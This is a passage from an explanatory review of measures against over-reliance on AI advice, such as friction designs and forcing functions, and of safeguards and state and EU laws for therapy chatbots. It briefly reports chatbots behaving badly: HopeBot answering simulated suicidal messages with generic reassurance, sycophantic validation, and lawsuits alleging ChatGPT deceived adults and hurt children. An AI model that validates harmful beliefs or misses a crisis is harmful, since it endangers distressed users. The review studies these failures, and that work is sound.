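The experiment cannot separate the effect of the click from the effect of the message. Several participants said the scores had persuaded them to rely on themselves, so the same scores might have worked without a second button. Fewer requests for help also may not mean less over-reliance. Some people looked at the AI's answer only to confirm their own or out of curiosity, and the researchers did not record what people would have answered without it.

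### Friction between chatbot turns

Designers can add effort to each exchange between a writer and a chatbot. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) compared six such designs in a study of 24 people. Each participant wrote eight texts of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power. They wrote one with each design, one with an ordinary chatbot and one alone. Afterwards they rated how strongly they felt that each text was their own, from 1 to 5. The average was 2.00 for the text written with the ordinary chatbot and 4.71 for the text written alone.

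| Design | Rise in sense of ownership over the ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|
| The chatbot replies only with questions | 2.25 |
| Prompts must have at least 20 words, and replies are about half as long as the prompt | 1.92 |
| The chatbot replies with one sentence at a time | 1.38 |
| Replies disappear after 15 seconds until the user reveals them again | 1.21 |
| Users draft their own answer before the chatbot replies | 1.04 |
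| Users must hold down four keys to read a reply | 1.00 |

Most designs also improved people's memory of what they had written. When participants tried to reproduce their texts later in the session, they averaged 0.38 out of 1 for text written with the ordinary chatbot, 0.78 for text written with the chatbot that only asked questions, and 0.88 for text written alone.

All six designs increased workload and took more time than the ordinary chatbot. A text took 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot and about twice as long with the two designs that raised ownership most. Every design took longer on average than writing without AI, so someone who wants to do their own thinking on a short opinion piece might do better to write it without the chatbot. The designs could be more worthwhile on longer tasks, where the chatbot saves more work.

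Chen and Gero did not measure over-reliance. The topics were matters of opinion, and the researchers planted no errors for people to catch. A stronger sense of ownership also does not guarantee better judgement, because people can feel that a text is theirs and still leave a chatbot's false claim in it.

One participant found the chatbot's questions useful for working out what to say, but they got in the way for another, who already had an argument and wanted facts to support it. Some people also got around the 20-word minimum. One typed long strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in text the chatbot had written earlier.

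Milder measures may have little effect. In *Investigating Interaction Friction in Generative AI*, Malaguti, Karran and colleagues (2025) added a summary or a form to a chatbot and found no significant effect on its perceived usefulness, mental effort or task performance.

### Power to adjust the output

Most of these measures aim to make people accept less advice, but letting people adjust the output can make them accept more, which helps when they rely on it too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who popularized the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015, tested this in 2018 in experiments where people forecast students' test scores. Participants could choose to use forecasts from a statistical model that was imperfect but generally more accurate than they were.

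Participants chose the model considerably more often when they could modify its forecasts, and they made better forecasts as a result. The size of the change they could make hardly mattered, which suggests that they wanted some control rather than a great deal of it. Those who could modify the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model was better than they were.

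Letting people make small adjustments to a model's forecasts can reduce the average error because more people use the model, even if their judgement doesn't improve. Suppose that people's own forecasts are off by 15 points on average and the model's by 10. If 40% of people use the model, the average error is 13 points. If permission to make small adjustments raises that share to 70%, the average error falls to 11.5, even if nobody's adjustments help. With a worse model that is off by 20 points, the same permission would raise the average error from 17 points to 18.5, though people might feel equally in control in both cases.

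Limiting how much users can change AI advice also limits the errors they can correct. Someone who may adjust a forecast by at most five points can correct only a small part of a 30-point error. Chatbot users can usually edit any word or ask for a new version, but they can make many changes without checking anything. Someone might shorten a letter, make it friendlier and come to regard it as their own work without noticing that it gives the wrong deadline.

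### How the measures compare

| Measure | Error it targets | Measured effect | Cost to the user | Length of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations that argue for an answer | Over-reliance and under-reliance | More acceptance of right and wrong advice, with no gain over showing confidence | Reading time and extra trust in wrong answers | One session |
| Explanations that make errors visible | Over-reliance | Fewer wrong suggestions accepted in large mazes | Little | One session |
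| Deciding first, waiting, or clicking to see advice | Over-reliance | Less over-reliance than with ordinary explanations | More effort and lower liking | One session |
| A question about the AI's assumptions | Over-reliance | Less over-reliance than with a what-if question, but no clear difference from no question | A short answer for each task | One session of about an hour |
| A general warning | Over-reliance | Fewer errors in one experiment and no clear change in another while the AI was on | A few seconds and possible distrust of good advice | One session of about 14 minutes |
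| An extra click with a reminder of scores | Over-reliance | Fewer requests for help, with accuracy about the same | A click and fewer requests where the AI was strong | One session of about half an hour |
| Friction between chatbot turns | Passive use of AI text | Stronger sense of ownership, with over-reliance not measured | More effort and more time than writing alone | One session of about an hour |
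| Adjustable output | Under-reliance | More use of a good model and better forecasts | Little, though it could also encourage use of a bad model | One session |

The effects are hard to rank because the experiments used different tasks, outcome measures and comparison conditions. Forcing functions have the clearest evidence of reducing over-reliance, but they were compared with explanations, which can themselves increase over-reliance. Making errors visible is the best option where a designer can do it, because users save effort and make fewer mistakes.

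### Habituation and friction that only annoys

These experiments were too short for participants to get used to the measures. Longer use would probably lead to habituation, meaning that people respond less to something as it becomes familiar. If an AI is right 95% of the time and a prompt interrupts every answer, a user who checks each one will find nothing wrong 19 times out of 20. After a few weeks, they may click through the prompt without thinking. A forcing function can make users respond without making them think, as happened within minutes with the participant who padded prompts with repeated letters.

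Even without habituation, a prompt on every answer can take up a lot of time. Suppose each prompt takes 20 seconds and helps users catch 30% of the errors they would otherwise have missed. Over 1,000 answers with 50 such errors, users would spend about five and a half hours on prompts and catch 15 more errors, or one every 22 minutes. With only ten such errors, each catch would take nearly two hours. That may be worthwhile for drug doses, but few people would spend that long checking restaurant suggestions.

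Showing the prompt only when the AI is unsure would take less of users' time. If the 200 least certain answers contained 30 of the 50 errors, users would catch nine more errors, spending about seven minutes for each additional error caught. They would also see fewer unnecessary prompts, which might slow habituation. But the prompt would not appear for the other 20 errors, which the AI made with confidence, and its absence might make users even less likely to question those answers.

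Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026), in *Drag or Traction*, observed that people reacted very differently to friction. They asked six designers to develop ideas with an AI tool that first worked normally, then hid every second word of its output, then revealed its text slowly, and finally answered in metaphors. One designer treated the metaphors as a game. Another, who normally copied the AI's text word for word, found every version "just annoying". A third coped with the earlier versions but gave up on the metaphors.

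Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so the third designer may have been tired by the end. The designer may also have disliked metaphors. Six people are too few to establish types of user, but the observation fits Buçinca and colleagues' result that people who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from forcing functions. Forcing functions may be least able to help the people who rely on AI most heavily.

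Friction is most likely to just annoy users when the effort doesn't help them judge whether the answer is right. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer gives users something to compare it with, and opening a source lets them find a mistake, but holding down four keys does neither. One of Chen and Gero's participants became preoccupied with handling the repeated loss of text under the designs that restricted access. The researchers had already discarded some versions that mainly obstructed people, including shaking text and random capital letters.

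Kocaballi and colleagues recommend telling users what friction is for and letting them turn it off. Chen and Gero point to ChatGPT's Study Mode, introduced in July 2025, which works through problems step by step. Users can turn it on or off. Making friction optional leaves the choice to users and avoids driving them away from a useful tool. But people who want a quick answer are likely to turn it off, even when they most need to check. A designer could make friction compulsory for the few decisions where an error would do serious harm and optional for the rest.

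An AI's advice may still influence people after they stop using it. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, unwarned people kept making the AI's characteristic mistake after the researchers switched it off, at four times the rate of people who had never used it. They were tested only minutes after the AI's last recommendation, so the habit may fade. Researchers could find out in a longer trial by following people for several weeks, planting occasional errors, and recording which right and wrong answers they accept, when they start clicking through the prompts, and how many stop using the tool.

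## Safeguards and legal duties for therapy chatbots

Interface measures such as warnings and forcing functions depend on users being able to check the advice. Someone who can't stop thinking about suicide may be too distressed to do so, and their illness may distort their judgement. For example, a depressed person may readily believe a reply that agrees they are a burden to their family. Therapy chatbots therefore need safeguards that work even when the user does not check the advice.

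In *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies of chatbots built for mental health. Developers had put most of their effort into the model. In 12 studies, they trained it further on selected material, such as therapy transcripts, and in nine they wrote instructions to limit what it said. People had much less protection while using the chatbot. Most studies reported no human monitoring, only two had a formal process for recording harm, and none defined what counted as an adverse event.

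Five studies excluded people with suicidal thoughts. That is a sensible precaution in an early trial, but it means researchers tested those chatbots mainly on people less likely to need the safeguards.

Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that chatbots with several layers of protection seemed to do consistently better than simpler ones. The evidence is weak because the chatbots had different users and tasks, and teams that look harder for failures find more of them. Therabot's staff found 13 replies to correct because they read every message. A chatbot with no recorded failures may have been safer, or nobody may have checked its replies for failures.

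### Telling users that it is an AI

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, companies must ensure that people know from the start when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that this lets people "calibrate their trust in the content accordingly". Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) has a similar rule for chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must notify users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human, and must always tell this to users they know to be minors.

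These rules protect people from being deceived into believing that a human counsellor is reading their messages. People who believe this may expect the counsellor to send help. But most adults who open ChatGPT already know it is an AI, so the rules change little for them.

Knowing that an adviser is an AI may also not change how much people rely on it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who thought a human had written a reply rated it higher but were no more influenced by its approval. Users can't judge how much to trust a chatbot from an AI label alone, because the label doesn't show how often the chatbot is wrong or on what subjects.

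Several chatbots in the review told users that the chatbot was not a replacement for professional therapy, and one team held a 30-minute video call with each participant before the study began. The makers of MindTalker, a chatbot for people with dementia, advised users to go through the introduction with a relative or carer. A relative may help more than an explanation, because they may later notice that something is wrong. Researchers would have to compare users who did and did not receive such an introduction to find out whether it makes people rely on a chatbot more appropriately.

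The European duty applies only when an AI communicates with people directly, not through a human intermediary. It therefore seems not to cover a therapist who checks an AI's drafts and sends them under their own name, although other rules might still require the therapist to tell patients about the AI.

### Detecting a crisis

Many mental health chatbots use a second program, called a classifier, to screen messages for signs of suicide or self-harm. After flagging a message, one student assistant in the review stopped using ChatGPT and showed a prewritten reply with details of crisis lines, while Clare, a commercial chatbot, directed people to crisis services and blocked further use of the app. Clare's developers had set its classifier to flag too many messages rather than too few, and human moderators reviewed what it flagged.

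Other systems had far fewer safeguards. HopeBot, which screened people for depression, relied on written instructions to GPT-3.5. When researchers sent it simulated suicidal messages, it gave generic reassurance instead of directing the user to emergency care. Several studies described no crisis procedure beyond general advice to seek help elsewhere.

Even a good classifier produces many false alarms, because few users are in crisis at any one time. Suppose that 150 of 100,000 users are in danger, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would raise about 1,130 alerts, of which 135 would be real. A more sensitive setting might catch 98% of people in danger but wrongly flag 5% of the others. It would find 12 more people in danger but raise about 5,140 alerts, 97% of them false.

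After dozens of false alarms, a reviewer may dismiss a real alert too quickly. Reviewers will also miss the 15 people the classifier failed to flag at the first setting, which is an omission error, unless somebody reads a sample of the unflagged conversations.

California's 2025 law forbids companion chatbots from operating without a published procedure for preventing suicidal content and referring users to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referral notices they issued. This count will not measure how many people in danger the software missed, or how many of those it flagged contacted anyone. A company could also raise its count by flagging more harmless messages.

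A referral leaves the hardest step to the user, who has to stop typing and call a stranger. A handover brings a human into the conversation, but someone has to be available at the time. Blocking the app, as Clare did, prevents a harmful reply but ends the only conversation the user had been willing to start.

Another California law, signed in September 2026, requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm by a minor. Companies could be liable if they fail to act (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A parent, unlike a chatbot, can remove a danger from the house or take a child to hospital. But at the error rates in the first example, operators would wrongly alert about seven families for every one they alerted correctly. Some teenagers might also stop confiding in the chatbot if they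 knew their parents could find out, particularly if their parents were part of the problem.

### Breaks and forbidden topics

California's 2025 law also requires operators to give users they know are minors a reminder at least every three hours during continuing conversations. The reminder must tell them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Operators don't have to remind adults, or children whose age they don't know.

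Few conversations last long enough to trigger a three-hour reminder. Participants in the Therabot trial used the app for an average of about six hours in total over eight weeks, so most would probably never have seen one. The reminder might help the few people who talk to a chatbot all evening, but someone who returns for an hour every night could become dependent without ever seeing it. People may also learn to dismiss a reminder that appears regularly. The 2026 law adds time limits for minors, which are harder to ignore, though one that ended a conversation during a crisis could do harm.

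The review describes a gentler way of ending sessions, used by the art therapy chatbot ArtTheraCat. Users could stop whenever they liked and then received a supportive message and a summary. This approach does not help users who don't want to stop.

Limiting a chatbot's topics reduces the ways it can go wrong. In some systems, the language model could only add friendly wording around fixed exercises. The chatbot TeaBot declined to answer when its classification of the user's thought was too uncertain. Another, Ana, used a suitable passage from an expert-checked library when it found one. But checked information does not guarantee good treatment, since even accurate reassurance can worsen health anxiety.

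### Supervision by clinicians

Only a few of the 21 chatbots had continuing human oversight. Trained counsellors supervised VCounselor in real time. ExpandXR, which uses AI characters to help people face feared situations, let therapists control the intensity and stop at any point. Therabot's staff reviewed its replies after it had sent them, when they could limit harm but no longer prevent it.

Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that people could review every message in ordinary use. Therabot's participants sent about 260 messages each over eight weeks. At that rate, a million users would send more than 32 million a week. Reading each reply for ten seconds would take about 2,250 full-time staff, or one for every 440 users. The readers would not all need to be therapists, but ten seconds is hardly enough to judge whether a kind reply lets someone avoid an exercise they need to do.

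The alternative is for software to choose what human supervisors read. Schuster, Plessen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Are Coming*, divide mental health AI into five levels. Systems at the third level can help over several sessions but need continuous oversight. Those at the fourth can handle most of a treatment and call for a human when they are unsure. They consider the fifth level, fully autonomous therapy, purely hypothetical with current technology. The paper offers a conceptual scheme and does not test any product. A fourth-level system would save therapists a great deal of time, but its supervisor would miss any mistake the system made with confidence.

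The European rule on human oversight mentions automation bias by name. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them safely. Overseers must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on the system.

Awareness is a low standard for human oversight. Vicente and Matute's participants knew roughly how often their AI was wrong and still accepted about a third of its wrong recommendations. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. Regulators could require companies to plant errors and count how many are caught, which would be better evidence of effective oversight than a signature.

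For remote biometric identification, Article 14 requires two qualified people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. Skitka found that students working in pairs made as many errors as students working alone. Separate checks might work better because the second person could not follow the first, but both would still be looking at the same answer from the machine.

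Article 14 also protects patients only through the people assigned to oversee a system. In a clinic, the overseer could be a psychologist. Someone using a chatbot alone at home is not a trained overseer, and telling them about automation bias would not give them a therapist's ability to recognise bad treatment.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* also relies on a reviewer. It forbids therapists to let AI generate treatment plans or recommendations unless they review and approve them. An approval doesn't show how long the therapist spent reviewing the plan, a problem that also arose with the psychologist in the Stockholm trial.

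The European Commission defines human review more exactly for the labelling of AI-written text. Companies need not label text on public matters, such as public health, if a person with relevant knowledge has deliberately examined its substance. Correcting the spelling does not count. A therapy law could borrow that definition, although inspectors would still struggle to prove that a reviewer had paid attention.

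### What companies do

The best-documented commercial system in the review is a generative version of Woebot. Its software first screened each message for inappropriate requests, then looked for an answer in the company's library, and passed the message and the answer to a language model with safety instructions. Further classifiers checked the model's reply for hate, sexual violence and self-harm before the user saw it.

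Before the trial, Woebot's developers tested the system with up to 42 invented users and found no violations of its rules against clinical advice, diagnoses and offensive language. A clean result with 42 invented users does not rule out a failure that affects as many as 7% of real users. During the trial, the developers recorded four cases of undesired behaviour, including a message that endorsed being hungover, but no serious harm.

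Clinicians in Britain's National Health Service used Limbic's product alongside group CBT, supervised it and monitored conversations for harmful replies. Its users therefore had a therapist, so a good safety record in that setting would not show that the software was safe for people without one.

The general-purpose chatbots that many more people use are harder to assess. Olisaeloka and colleagues note that companies may have safeguards they never describe in research journals. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's protections in October 2025 and supported California's 2026 law, which it said "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". This support does not show how well ChatGPT protects people in distress.

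In October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). If the cases reach trial, they may make public internal records that outsiders could use to judge the company's safeguards.

### Which duties apply and when

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in American states in 2026. The table covers the laws that most directly affect people who seek emotional support.

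| Law | Whom or what it covers | Main duty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI that talks directly with people | Tell people it is an AI, unless this is obvious | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI | Make effective human oversight possible | Applies from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Illinois, 2025 | Anyone offering therapy to the public | A licensed professional must conduct the therapy | Took effect on becoming law |
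| California, 2025 | Companion chatbots | AI notices, a suicide procedure and break reminders for known minors | Signed 13 October 2025, with annual reports from July 2027 |
| California, 2026 | Chatbots used by minors | Time limits, safety plans and alerts to parents | Signed 10 September 2026 |
| New York, 2026 | Companion chatbots used by minors | Avoid a dozen kinds of "unsafe" feature | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

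California's 2026 law amends the part of the 2025 law that covers notices, the crisis procedure and break reminders, so companies cannot rely on the original wording alone (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2026).

The European dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects a delay the EU adopted in July 2026. According to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late, which made the rules more burdensome than expected. The regulation also weakened a duty that affects human reviewers. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support their learning.

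Verdantix's *The EU AI Act Omnibus* gives medical devices as an example of products subject to the August 2028 deadline. Article 14 could therefore apply to a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression, if it counts as a high-risk medical device. A companion or general-purpose chatbot that makes no medical claim is less likely to qualify, even if many of its users are depressed. A company can influence which rules apply through the way it describes its product, but users in distress may treat both kinds of chatbot the same way.

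The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, was still considering how to oversee generative AI mental health tools when Olisaeloka and colleagues published their review in May 2026. They report that the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee stressed the need to monitor products after release, define adverse events specific to AI, and give users in crisis a way to reach a human. These recommendations address the main gaps the review identified, but they do not bind companies.

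### Whether to ban AI therapy

Illinois forbids anyone from providing or advertising therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but not to communicate therapeutically with clients. They need the client's specific written consent to use it with a recorded or transcribed session, and agreeing to general terms of use is not enough. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy.

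*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. California's legislature passed a similar bill with very few votes against, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026 (LegiScan, *Mental health professionals*, 2026). Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, wanted to let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy, according to *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026).

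Supporters of such laws argue that patients cannot judge the quality of treatment for themselves, which is why states license human therapists. A therapist who harms a patient can lose their licence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in *Mental health professionals* (2026) of over-reliance on "AI therapists" without clinical oversight. In a press release from Senator Steve Padilla, Joy Alafia of the state's association of marriage and family therapists objected that AI can "simply provide validation versus providing true therapeutic guidance". Her association's members compete with chatbots, but the evidence on sycophancy gives her objection some support.

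One argument against a ban is that some people have no access to a therapist. Senator Steve Padilla acknowledged in *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products* that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few providers. Schuster and colleagues cite a survey of 2,000 people in wartime Ukraine, in which 3.9% had consulted a psychologist or psychiatrist and 2.8% had turned to a language model for psychological support. The survey shows that people use chatbots for support but doesn't show whether they benefit. Per Carlbring, one of Schuster's coauthors, has received fees from OpenAI. Still, the trials described earlier suggest a small short-term benefit for depression compared with no treatment, and a ban could take that away from people who would otherwise get nothing.

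A supporter of the Illinois law could reply that these people can still use self-help books, which the law allows, and that the trials have not shown chatbots to be better than books. A book also cannot agree with a reader's delusion. But people give up on books too, and some may write to a chatbot about things they would never look up.

The effect of banning a therapy chatbot depends largely on what its users do next. Suppose a ban closes a chatbot with 1,000 users, and 100 of them find a therapist, 600 switch to a general-purpose chatbot and 300 get no help. The 100 probably gain, and the 300 may lose a small benefit. The ban helps the 600 only if the general-purpose chatbot is safer than the one they used before. States could estimate the real numbers by surveying people before and after a ban.

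Illinois's law clearly covers a product that advertises AI therapy, but it is less certain to cover a general-purpose chatbot that never claims to offer therapy. Most of the severe harms that Diel and colleagues found involved general-purpose chatbots. If the law removes purpose-built products with crisis procedures and leaves general-purpose chatbots available, it could move vulnerable people to something less safe. It would still help by stopping companies from calling an untested chatbot a therapist, a word that leads people to expect training and accountability.

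The Illinois law also prohibits therapists from allowing AI to "detect emotions or mental states". Read literally, that could stop a therapist from using software to flag suicidal messages between sessions, which would be a useful safeguard. California, by contrast, requires companion chatbots to respond to such messages.

A narrower law could ban false claims about therapy and allow supervised products that have passed a trial. Olisaeloka and colleagues favour independent testing and continuous monitoring, with stricter oversight for riskier systems. Patients could then use a chatbot once there was evidence that it worked. But models change quickly, so regulators would have to decide how large a change requires a new trial, and small developers might not be able to afford one. People without a therapist would have to wait for trial results, and many would probably use a general-purpose chatbot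 in the meantime.
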